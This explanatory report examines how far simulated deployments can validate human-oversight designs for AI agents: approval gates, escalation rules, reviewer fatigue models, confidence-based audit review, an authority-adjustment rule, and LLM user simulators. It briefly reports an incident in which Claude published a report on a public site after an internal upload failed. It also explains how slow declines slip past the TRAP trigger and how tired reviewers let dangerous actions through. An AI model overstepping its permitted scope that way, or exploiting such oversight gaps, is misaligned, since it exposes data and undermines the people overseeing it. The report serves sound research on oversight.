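# How far simulated deployments can validate designs for human oversight of AI agents

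## What an oversight design is and what a simulation of it contains

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run programs, edit files, send messages or make purchases, and it chooses its own next step instead of following a fixed script. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as working in a loop in which they make a plan, take a step, look at what happened and correct their course, until they have finished or have to ask a person. An agent's mistake can do damage directly, for example by deleting a database, whereas a chatbot's mistake does no damage until somebody acts on it.

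For that reason, developers of agents usually keep a person involved in the agent's work or supervising it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They add that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Its reliability depends heavily on the oversight design, which is the set of rules for what a reviewer sees, when, with what information and with what power to act. A reviewer is a person who checks an agent's actions or results and can stop or change them. Researchers have tested many such designs only in simulated deployments, studies that run on artificial or replayed work and model at least part of the human role. How much such a study can establish depends on what it contains.

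### Forms of oversight

A developer might tell a coding agent on their computer to fix a failing test, and to ask before it runs risky commands. The agent reads some files, edits two of them, runs the tests, and then proposes to delete a folder. A mistaken deletion would take a few minutes to fix if the folder holds downloaded libraries, but the loss would be permanent if it holds the only copy of some data. The command would look nearly the same on the screen in both cases. How well the developer's instruction protects against such a mistake depends largely on what "ask" means.

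Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers several answers as settings. In its Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The developer sees the deletion in advance and can refuse it, but must also answer a great many other requests.

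Plan approval moves the developer's decision earlier. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the developer accepts the proposal. The developer judges a strategy, such as "clear out old build folders", and may never look at the command that carries it out.

A third arrangement is escalation, in which selected actions or results go to a reviewer and the rest proceed automatically. The selection may be based on a fixed list of commands, a risk score from a second model, or the agent's own stated confidence. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, automates much of this process. A second model reviews actions and blocks the dangerous ones itself. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the developer, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual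 approvals (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Developers can also watch the agent's log as it runs and interrupt it, or review the finished changes afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they rarely monitored in real time and talked most about reviewing afterwards. Reviewing afterwards suits edits that a version-control system can undo, but it can't recover data if the agent has deleted the only copy. Some interviewees also exercised oversight before the agent started, for instance by listing things it must never delete.

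*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the user's possible roles into five levels. The user is a collaborator at the second level, an approver at the fourth and, at the fifth, an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. One session can combine several forms of oversight, such as a list of forbidden commands, an approved plan, a classifier and a final review of the changes. The design also includes what the reviewer sees when an action is escalated. If an agent asks to delete a folder, one program might show the reviewer only the command, while another might list the folder's contents. A simulation that models only which actions reach the reviewer would treat these two programs as the same.

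### The five components of a simulated deployment

Simulations cost little, can be repeated exactly, and put no real data at risk. Experiments on people are slower. To measure how often reviewers stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and got evidence from only one planted command per tester. A simulation can also include disasters too rare to wait for, which even very large records of real use may not contain. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before releasing it, and its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of this method at behaviour that occurs about once in 200,000 messages, so somebody has to write test cases for anything rarer.

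Every simulated deployment of an oversight design has five components, and each may come from life, from a record or from the researcher's head.

| Component | Real | Replayed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of work | Tasks as they arrive | Logged tasks or actions | Hand-written cases, planted attacks |
| Agent | A running model with live tools | Saved runs | A running model with imitation tools, or a bare list of actions |
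| Reviewer | People doing their own jobs | Logged human decisions | A reviewer model: a fixed error rate, a formula or a language model |
| Horizon | Weeks or months of use | The order and timing of past sessions | A synthetic horizon, such as 100 steps with a scripted failure |
| Costs of errors | Losses and review hours as they occur | Losses from past incidents | A table of points |

The **stream of work** determines how common dangerous actions are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a coding agent's approval gate with 125 hand-labelled actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. On Turan's labels, which the paper acknowledges are one person's judgments, 83 of the 125 (two thirds) should not run without a person's approval. Anthropic, by contrast, considers most permission prompts in Claude Code safe and routine. Reviewing actions when two in three are dangerous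 is a different job from reviewing them when one in a thousand is, so a catch rate measured in the first setting may not hold in the second. Invented cases are convenient because their author knows the intended answer, whereas someone has to work out afterwards which logged actions were dangerous. A simulation can also combine real and invented material. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work.

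The **agent** includes more than the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the unit of study as a model, the software around it, the environment it acts on and the user who delegates the task, since a change in the software alone can change the results. Replaying saved runs takes less work than running a live agent, but *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it works only if review comes after the agent has finished. Researchers can then test many escalation rules on the same runs. If the reviewer can step in midway, a refusal changes what the agent does next, so researchers must run or simulate the agent afresh for each rule. For example, if the developer refuses the coding agent's deletion, the agent may try a different command. In one incident inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude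 published it on a public site instead.

A language model can imitate an agent's tools well. OpenAI used a second language model to play the part of the tools, and a judge compared real runs with simulated ones. At first, the simulated runs passed as real 11.6% of the time. Giving the second model access to the code repository and a database of past tool responses raised this to 49.5%, where 50% is chance. This simulation covered the agent's surroundings and did not include a human reviewer.

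The **reviewer model** may be as simple as "the reviewer is right 90% of the time". In Turan's formula, the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Other studies have a language model play the reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues allow the reviewer's success rate to be either measured or assumed, and they attach no statistical confidence to the assumed part of a result. They are right not to, because running thousands of simulated cases reduces uncertainty about the agent but not about the human reviewer.

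The **horizon** is easy to overlook, and it involves both how time is measured and how long a run lasts. Turan's formula counts the reviewer's time in escalations, so it leaves out breaks such as lunch and weekends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. A 100-step horizon is much longer than most of those systems ran without intervention, though it may suit newer ones.

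The **penalties** a simulation assigns can determine its result. Turan assigns 1 point to a false alarm (escalating a safe action) and 50 to letting through an action that should have been blocked. Suppose an action is catastrophic with probability *p* and otherwise safe. Letting it run incurs 50*p* points on average, while escalating it incurs 1 point either way, so escalating is better whenever *p* exceeds 2%. With a penalty of 10 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 10%. The policy with the lowest penalty in Turan escalated almost everything, and the paper acknowledges that a less extreme penalty would shift this result.

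### How much danger gets through

For an approval gate to stop a dangerous action, the rule must escalate it and the reviewer must then catch it. Let *e* be the share of dangerous actions that the rule escalates. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of dangerous items shown to the reviewer that the reviewer stops. The gate stops a share *e·c*, so the share that gets through is

**1 − e·c**

With *e* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.9, 19% of dangerous actions get through. If *c* falls to 0.2, 82% do, and escalating every dangerous action would reduce that only to 80%. The two factors enter the formula in the same way, so the reviewer's true catch rate matters as much as the escalation rule. But *e* is far easier to measure, because it requires a set of labelled actions, while *c* requires human reviewers. Low values of *c* are plausible, since Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands.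 At that catch rate, a rule with *e* = 0.9 would let 88% of dangerous actions through.

The formula can also show how good the reviewer must be. If no more than 20% of dangerous actions may pass and the rule escalates 90% of them, the reviewer must catch at least 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of those escalated. If the rule escalates less than 80%, even a perfect reviewer cannot meet the target. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of break-even figure, the weakest human review under which a design still meets its target, because an organisation can then check whether its own staff reach it.

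The arithmetic is exact as long as *c* is the catch rate for the actions this rule escalates, reviewed under this load. A catch rate measured under a different rule or load may not hold, because changing *e* can change *c*. A more selective rule may send reviewers harder cases, as Chatrath and colleagues point out, and a less selective one sends them more cases. The formula also leaves out false alarms, severity, and the number of dangerous actions. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the difference between 19% and 82% is the difference between about two dangerous actions getting through and about eight.

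### Four claims and two kinds of validity

The most modest claim a study can make is that the rule behaves as specified, meaning that the program blocks every command on the forbidden list and returns to manual approval after the third block in a row. Invented cases are ideal for testing this because the tester can construct one for each branch of the rule. This is ordinary software testing, which is worth doing and requires no model of a human being.

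A more interesting claim is that design A is better than design B. This requires relative validity, meaning that the simulation ranks designs in the same order as real use would. Absolute validity is stronger and means that the simulation gives the same numbers, such as catch rates, as real use would. Both terms come from research on driving simulators. *Beyond Basics* gives the example of sober and drunk drivers, whose measurements may differ between simulator and road even though alcohol has a similar effect in both. A ranking is enough to choose between two designs that cost the same, but if the safer one needs twice as many reviewers, the buyer also wants to know how much safer it is.

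Relative validity is less demanding than absolute validity, but a simulation can still rank designs wrongly. Suppose design A escalates 95% of dangerous actions along with many harmless ones, and design B escalates 70% with few false alarms. A simulation that fixes the catch rate at 0.9 lets 14.5% of dangerous actions through under A and 37% under B. Now suppose real reviewers are overloaded under A and catch only 30% of the dangerous actions escalated to them, but catch 80% under B. Then A lets through 71.5% and B 44%, which reverses the ranking. When both designs are given the same catch rate, the one with the higher *e* always lets fewer dangerous actions through, whatever rate the researcher picks. Such a simulation compares the escalation rules but doesn't test how well reviewers perform under each design.

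A claim that a system reaches a stated level of safety, such as letting through fewer than 5% of dangerous actions, needs absolute validity. One successful run is not enough because, as Zhu and Cai observe, showing that a system can do something does not show how often it will. Predicting the level is also much harder than predicting the direction of a change, even without a human in the simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues on OpenAI's replay method, compares forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13 larger changes that could also be compared with OpenAI's older tests. But it predicted one kind of misbehaviour at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. OpenAI could detect this error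 because it later ran the same measurement on real traffic.

The most ambitious claim is that the system will stay at that level over months. To support it, the numbers must be right at the start and stay right, so the horizon must include whatever changes in the meantime. Both users and products change. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for long stretches instead of approving each step, and interrupt it more often on complex tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans in auto mode, so by autumn a study of manual approval from that spring would have described a setting that many new users never saw. A synthetic horizon of 100 steps includes such shifts only if its author writes them in, and the result then depends on how well the author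 guessed.

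## Simulations with a modelled human reviewer

A simulated deployment can leave out the reviewer and test only what the agent does. For example, Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate test scenarios for agents from formal descriptions of industry regulations. Leaving out the reviewer is harder when the simulation is testing an oversight design, because the design depends on how someone responds to an escalation, and the simulation has to supply that response.

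Four studies from 2026 treat the human reviewer in different ways. Turan uses a formula in which the reviewer tires, as does FALCON, a system that divides image classification between a person and an AI. READY, a method from Chatrath and colleagues, gives the reviewer a constant success rate. TRAP, a rule for raising and lowering an agent's authority, has no reviewer and acts on a computed score. Each study mixes real or realistic material with invented material, and its results about oversight come mainly from the invented material.

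### A reviewer who tires with each request

Turan's 125 actions are ones a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server (a test copy of a live system). The hand-made labels classify 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions that should never run. The hard cases include 54 ambiguous actions, 23 whose purpose is hidden and 12 that look alarming but are harmless.

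A program called the guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku model for the rest. It escalates every action that scores at or above a threshold. The scores are therefore real outputs of a working program. The guard was weak, because it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating almost every safe one too. Replacing Haiku with the stronger Claude Sonnet helped only modestly.

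The reviewer is invented. In symbols, their reliability at the ℓ-th review is

**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))**

where C is the number of reviews they can do before tiring. With C = 25, reliability is down to 90% at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

With a lower threshold, the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but sends more actions to the reviewer. Turan tried a range of thresholds in simulation and found that the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated 64% to 72% of actions, depending on C. With C = 25, 42% of dangerous actions got through at the best threshold, compared with 57% when the guard escalated everything.

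The figure for full escalation can be approximated by hand. With C = 25, the first 25 reviews are perfect. The next 40 have an average reliability of 59%, equivalent to 23.6 perfect reviews, and the last 60, at 20% each, are equivalent to 12. The total is 60.6 out of 125, an average reliability of about 48.5%. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list, about 51.5% of them get through. Turan's 57% is a little higher, which suggests that the dangerous actions are somewhat late in the list. The calculation uses only the number of actions and their positions in the list, with no information about what the actions are.

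Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and claims only the shape of the curve. The paper treats the percentages as lower bounds because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. This is a fair point about the starting value, since the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers is below even that of the formula's exhausted reviewer. But the percentages could also be too high, because the load counter never goes down. If the reviewer handled the same 125 requests at 25 a day and began each day fresh, the formula would give perfect reliability throughout, and no dangerous action would get through.

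The definition of danger includes the 52 actions that need approval, but a careful reviewer might rightly approve many of those, such as a sensible deployment to a staging server. The 42% and 57% therefore can't be read as rates of harm, even if the fatigue curve is right.

### When the riskiest actions come first

The harm from over-escalation requires both fatigue and a review order in which a lower threshold inserts new requests among the old ones.

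Suppose the guard escalates one extra action early on, while the reviewer is fresh, in a queue long enough to reach the 20% floor. That action gets a perfect review, but every later request moves back one place. The requests on the declining stretch each lose two percentage points of reliability, and that stretch has 40 places, so the loss adds up to 0.8 of a perfect review. Let *p* be the probability that the extra action is dangerous, and *q* the share of dangerous actions among the requests on that stretch. The expected number of dangerous actions caught then changes by

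**p − 0.8q**

About two thirds of the actions in Turan's list are dangerous. With *q* at two thirds, the extra review helps only if *p* is above 53%, and each review spent on a harmless action reduces the number of dangerous actions caught by about 0.5 on average.

Now suppose the reviewer takes the riskiest actions first, according to the guard's score. A lower threshold then adds requests only at the end of the queue, and the earlier ones keep their places. Write *yᵢ* = 1 if the *i*-th action in the queue is dangerous and 0 if it is safe, and let *N* be the total number of dangerous actions. After *n* reviews, the share of danger let through is

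**D(n) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ yᵢ r(i), summed over i = 1 to n**

One more review changes this by −*yₙ₊₁ r(n+1)/N*, which is never positive. A dangerous action added at the end still has at least a 20% chance of being caught, and adding a safe one has no effect. More review therefore never lets more danger through, even though the reviewer tires exactly as before. This holds even if the guard ranks actions poorly, as long as new escalations are added at the end.

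The table sets Turan's results beside the same formula applied to two other orders of review.

| Capacity C | Lowest danger let through, with escalation rate | Everything escalated, Turan's result | Everything escalated, danger evenly spread | Everything escalated, all danger first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% at 64% | 69% | 61.1% | 51.6% |
| 25 | 42% at 64% | 57% | 51.5% | 37.1% |
| 50 | 22% at 72% | 39% | 35.5% | 13.5% |

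The last column requires a guard that ranks every dangerous action above every safe one, which this guard cannot do, but the column shows how much the order of the actions matters. With C = 25, everything escalated, and the same reviewer and actions, 37% of the danger gets through if the dangerous actions all come first and 74% if they all come last.

This is an inference from the model, and it applies only where actions can wait. A reviewer checking a day's finished code changes, or a batch of payments due at midnight, can sort the queue by risk. But a coding agent that asks whether it may delete a folder needs an answer before it can continue, and the reviewer can't rank its request against requests that don't exist yet. Over-escalation therefore still does harm in live approval, if people tire roughly as Turan supposes. Sorting could also work less well with real people, because a reviewer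 who sees 125 requests waiting may hurry from the first one, which the formula doesn't account for.

### A tiring expert who shares the work with an AI

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their paper is part of learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to an expert. Much of this work uses synthetic experts with fixed error rates. For instance, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) tests a fraud-detection system called DeCCaF on synthetic expert predictions. DeCCaF limits how many cases the experts can take, but according to Turan each expert's error rate stays the same.

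FALCON, the system that Zhang and colleagues developed, takes the expert's workload into account. The images in their tests are real, as are the AI classifiers. There are four sets: everyday objects, photographs sorted by emotion, microscope images of collagen fibres, and patches of colon tissue. The expert is simulated, with an accuracy *w* that depends on *n*, the number of images the expert has already handled:

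**Warm-up, up to image P: w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (n/P)²**

**Fatigue, after image P: w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − M)))**

Here *w₀* is the starting accuracy, *w_peak* the best and *w_base* the worst. *M* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets its steepness. A typical expert with parameters from the ranges used for colon tissue would start at 85% accuracy, reach 95% after 5 images, drop to 80% after 40 and be close to 66% after 70.

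The workload counter *n* goes up by one when the expert gets an image and doesn't change when the AI takes it. It resets to zero at the start of each run of 100 or 200 images, and Zhang and colleagues intend this reset to approximate a night's rest. The simulation picks new curve parameters for every run. FALCON takes the image and the counter as input and learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct final answer and limits on how much work it may send to the expert.

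When the simulated expert makes a mistake, the program picks a wrong label at random. The chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the image, so a confusing patch of tissue is no harder for this expert than a textbook example. That assumption favours deferring difficult cases to the expert. A real pathologist would probably struggle with some of the patches the AI gets wrong, so deferring them would help less.

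Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that treat the expert's accuracy as constant. They plotted accuracy against the share of images that the AI handles and measured the area under the curve, scored out of 100. FALCON scored 74.0 on images of everyday objects, against 71.0 for the best of the other methods. Its leads on the other image sets were smaller: 86.1 against 84.6 on collagen, 64.4 against 63.3 on emotions, and 84.1 against 83.2 on colon tissue.

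In a further experiment, on everyday objects, FALCON's advantage was larger when the expert tired faster. The team tested three kinds of expert and retrained every method for each. FALCON led the best rival by 0.8 points when the expert's accuracy stayed high, by 3.8 under normal fatigue and by 5.0 under rapid fatigue. Zhang and colleagues also found that mixing human and AI decisions added little when the expert hardly tired, and that mixed teams beat both the AI alone and the human alone only when fatigue was substantial. The case for this design therefore depends on how much the intended users tire, which is an input to the simulation.

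The paper's "Real-world Human Studies" section contains no new experiment on people. It takes its fatigue curve from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), a study of radiologists reading breast X-rays. Zhang and colleagues report that the radiologists' rate of correct recalls (calling a woman back for further tests) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied this curve to the simulated expert, tested it on the colon tissue, and found that FALCON again beat its rivals.

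The X-ray evidence concerns the rate of correct recalls, while the colon tissue task measures accuracy at sorting tissue into four classes. Cowley and Gale also describe a decline after 70 or 80 minutes of reading, whereas FALCON's counter tracks the number of images and ignores time. The check still makes the assumed size of the decline more plausible, because trained people doing careful visual work have shown a similar one. (A later study, *The time course of cancer detection performance*, also found that recall rates fell as sessions went on, though fewer recalls can mean fewer unnecessary ones.) But the check can't show how a pathologist would perform alongside FALCON, which changes both the number and the mix of cases the pathologist sees. Zhang and colleagues list the reliance on simulated humans among their limitations.

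### A reviewer who is right 90% of the time

Of the four, READY has the strongest evidence about the agents. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits each, for a total of 12,000 runs. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous) and states its confidence. Every case had a reference verdict.

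The oversight design accepts a verdict if the agent's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a clinician. If *c* is the share of verdicts accepted automatically, *a* the accuracy of those verdicts and *h* the reviewer's success rate on the rest, the reliability of the whole system is

**R = c·a + (1 − c)·h**

The team split the cases at random into two halves of 375. They used one half to choose, for each agent, the threshold that needed the least human review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points. Then they fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound still met the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed, compared with 46% without the five-point margin.

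The best-known result compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Working alone, they were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. About 84% of Sonnet 5's automatically accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

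However, no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, regardless of which cases were escalated or how many. For GPT-5.4, these assumed successes account for 0.392 × 0.9, or 35 percentage points, of the overall reliability of 82.8%. The assumption also meant that none of the designs could exceed 90% reliability.

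The researchers repeated the whole procedure with other success rates. The table shows how much human review three of the agents then needed at the 76% target.

| Assumed reviewer success | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 56.0% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 41.6% (did not qualify) |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 41.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 41.6% |

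Sonnet 5 needs less review than GPT-5.4 in every row, but the gap is 27 percentage points with reviewers who succeed 80% of the time and less than 2 with perfect reviewers. GPT-5.6-Luna needs less review than GPT-5.4 when reviewers succeed 80% of the time, but more when they succeed 90% of the time. At 80%, nine of the 16 systems can qualify only by sending every case to a person, compared with one at 90%.

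Assuming the same reviewer success rate for every agent is also questionable, because each agent escalates a different selection of cases. When the agents answered "medically ambiguous", they matched the reference only 34% of the time. They also stated lower confidence on average than for other verdicts, so reviewers would see a disproportionate number of these cases. If clinicians also find them hard, reviewers' success rate on escalated cases could be well below their rate on audits in general, and it could differ between agents.

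The break-even figures partly address this problem. At the thresholds chosen for the main comparison, GPT-5.4 still qualifies if reviewers succeed at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they succeed at least 67.7% of the time. However, others can easily omit the 90% assumption when they cite the main result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents the 39.2% and 29.6% figures as evidence that READY "makes oversight cost measurable", in a sentence that gives the 76% target but not the assumed 90% reviewer success rate.

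### A score in place of human judgment

An oversight design can also change how much an agent may do without asking. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule of this kind called TRAP, for Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy. It moves an agent between six levels of authority according to a readiness score:

**readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk**

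The program that applies the rule is real, but little else in this study is. There is no agent, and the levels carry no actual permissions. A generator produces 100 artificial histories of trust, stability and risk, each 100 intervals long. Every history starts with normal operation, has a failure at interval 40 and begins to recover at interval 60. Only the size of the changes and the amount of fluctuation in the signals vary randomly.

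TRAP raises the authority level slowly and lowers it quickly. The level rises by one only after three consecutive readiness readings clearly above the current band. If readiness falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval, the level drops at once to whatever the new reading supports. Otherwise it stays the same. Shihab and colleagues compare this with a symmetric rule, which requires three consecutive readings to move the level in either direction.

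In the main experiment, the failure was abrupt and TRAP did well. It cut authority in the same interval as the failure, two intervals sooner than the symmetric rule. Once the recovery started, TRAP took about 11 intervals on average to begin restoring authority, compared with 17 for the symmetric rule.

The researchers then spread a decline of the same size over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table shows how many of the 20 intervals between failure and recovery the agent had more authority than its readiness supported.

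| Decline spread over | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Authority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

When a failure is spread over ten steps instead of happening in one, TRAP goes from by far the best of the three to roughly the same as doing nothing. A typical failure lowers readiness from about 0.52 to 0.22. If this happens in one step, the fall of 0.30 triggers the restriction. Over ten steps, readiness falls by about 0.03 at a time, which never reaches the 0.10 needed to trigger the restriction, so the agent keeps its authority however low its readiness ends up.

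Shihab and colleagues point out that anyone could work this out from the rule without running a simulation. The simulation was still useful because it measured how long the excess authority lasted and corrected a prediction the team had written down beforehand. They had predicted that slower declines would mean more intervals of excess authority, but the number fell because readiness took longer to drop below the level the agent held. They suggest fixing the problem by adding a second trigger based on how low readiness is, but they have not tested this.

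The study can't detect a wrong readiness score, because it defines excess authority by comparison with the same score that TRAP uses. If an agent behaved dangerously while its trust and stability readings stayed high, the simulation would record no excess authority. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not an independent safety outcome.

### What the error bars measure

Simulation results often have very narrow margins of error. Suppose a program simulates a million reviews by a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. The measured catch rate will be 90%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. The margin is narrow because of the number of runs, and it would be just as narrow if the real reviewers had a catch rate of 40%.

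Under an abrupt failure, TRAP spent 8.98 fewer intervals with excess authority than the symmetric rule (95% interval 7.86 to 10.10). When the same decline took five intervals, TRAP spent 8.80 more (95% interval 7.72 to 9.88). Both results are statistically clear, but they point in opposite directions because the researchers changed how quickly the decline happened in the script. Shihab and colleagues correctly write that their intervals describe "sampling variation of the trace generator only".

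The same applies to FALCON, whose scores varied by about 0.1 points across three training runs, while its lead over the best rival ranged from 0.8 to 5.0 points depending on the assumed fatigue. Turan reports that a measure of the guard's performance was 0.374 ± 0.002 over three runs, but this spread does not include uncertainty about the reviewer's fatigue curve. Changing C from 10 to 50 lowers the danger let through at the best setting from 56% to 22%.

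Error bars of this kind are useful for showing whether a difference between two designs could be due to the random numbers alone. For uncertainty about people, it is more informative to change the reviewer model and see which conclusions still hold, as Chatrath and colleagues did with their five success rates.

### What these horizons leave out

Turan's simulation ends after 125 requests at most, and FALCON's runs end after 100 or 200 images. READY treats its audits as separate cases with no order in time. TRAP's 100 intervals could each be seconds or weeks long, because nothing in the simulation depends on their length. An organisation that adopts an oversight design will use it for months, and several things can change in that time.

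*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests can erode scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before a specific failure gets through. This habit differs from the fatigue in these models because a night's sleep may not cure it. A well-rested reviewer who has approved several thousand harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. FALCON excludes this possibility because it resets the expert every day. Simulating a hundred days instead of one would not help, since the expert would begin each day with no memory of the others.

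People who mostly check an agent's work can lose skill because they get less practice at doing the work themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this among the ways oversight can decay. A 90% success rate might be accurate for clinicians who have spent years auditing records themselves, but too high for the same clinicians after agents have handled most of the audits for two years. None of the four simulations makes a reviewer's skill depend on how much practice the oversight design allows.

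When experienced reviewers leave, their replacements may not know which of the agent's habits to watch for. FALCON comes closest to simulating this turnover, since each run begins with a newly drawn expert. But every expert is drawn from the same range of abilities, and the warm-up of at most 20 images is too short for learning a job.

A new version of the agent may make different mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues partly address this by requiring a fresh evaluation after any material change to the agent, its tools or its surrounding software. They leave open how an organisation should monitor a system in use and decide when it needs requalifying. Re-evaluating the agent also does not retest the reviewer. If the new version makes fewer but more convincing errors, the old estimate of the reviewer's success rate may no longer apply.

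Some of these changes could improve oversight. Reviewers may learn an agent's typical mistakes, and an updated agent may attempt fewer dangerous actions. The simulations can't show which effects will dominate, but READY's break-even figures can show how much decline in reviewer success a design would tolerate. If reviewers started at 90% success and lost half a percentage point each week (an invented rate), GPT-5.4's threshold would stop qualifying after 19 weeks and Sonnet 5's after about 45, even if the agents and the cases stayed the same. An organisation that measured its own reviewers' rate of decline could use the same calculation to decide how often to test them.

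## Language models standing in for people

The formulas that Turan and Zhang and colleagues use for a tiring reviewer depend on how many items the reviewer has handled, but not on what the items contain. A language model standing in for the reviewer can read the items. The researcher gives the model a role, such as a developer who must approve or refuse an agent's commands, and shows it what a person in that role would see. The instructions may include a persona, a short invented biography (Turan also tried three reviewer personas). The researcher then treats the model's replies as that person's.

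A stand-in can produce behaviour, such as a customer's next message or a reviewer's refusal to approve a deletion. It can also produce ratings, such as a score for how well the agent explained itself. These uses need separate evidence, because a model might make the same decisions as people but rate the agent much higher. Most of the evidence so far concerns simulated customers, because tests of customer-service agents rely on them heavily.

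### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and language-model customers in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop under company rules. Each task gives the customer a goal and some facts, and a language model normally plays the customer. The team recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same roles. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

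In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered every part of the request in full sentences, saying that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once than people did, and were less likely to use accusing language.

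The researchers combined such differences into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of its six components describe behaviour: communication style (D1), how the customer gives out information (D2), clarification (D3) and reaction to errors (D4). Each is an average over several rates, such as the share of polite messages. If a rate is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

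**100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)**

Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o scores 6.7 for short messages (1% against 29%) and 47.6 for politeness (49% against 15.3%).

The fifth component compares outcomes. Zhou's team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and took the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, weighted by the number of tasks (ECE). The last component is the average difference between the model's and people's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1 (MAE). The index is then

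**(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + 100·(1 − MAE)) / 6**

Different groups of people, compared with one another, score 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

| Who plays the customer | Communication style | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Gap in success rates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 points | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 points | 76.0 |
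| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 points | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.6 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 12.3 points | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 points | 61.9 |
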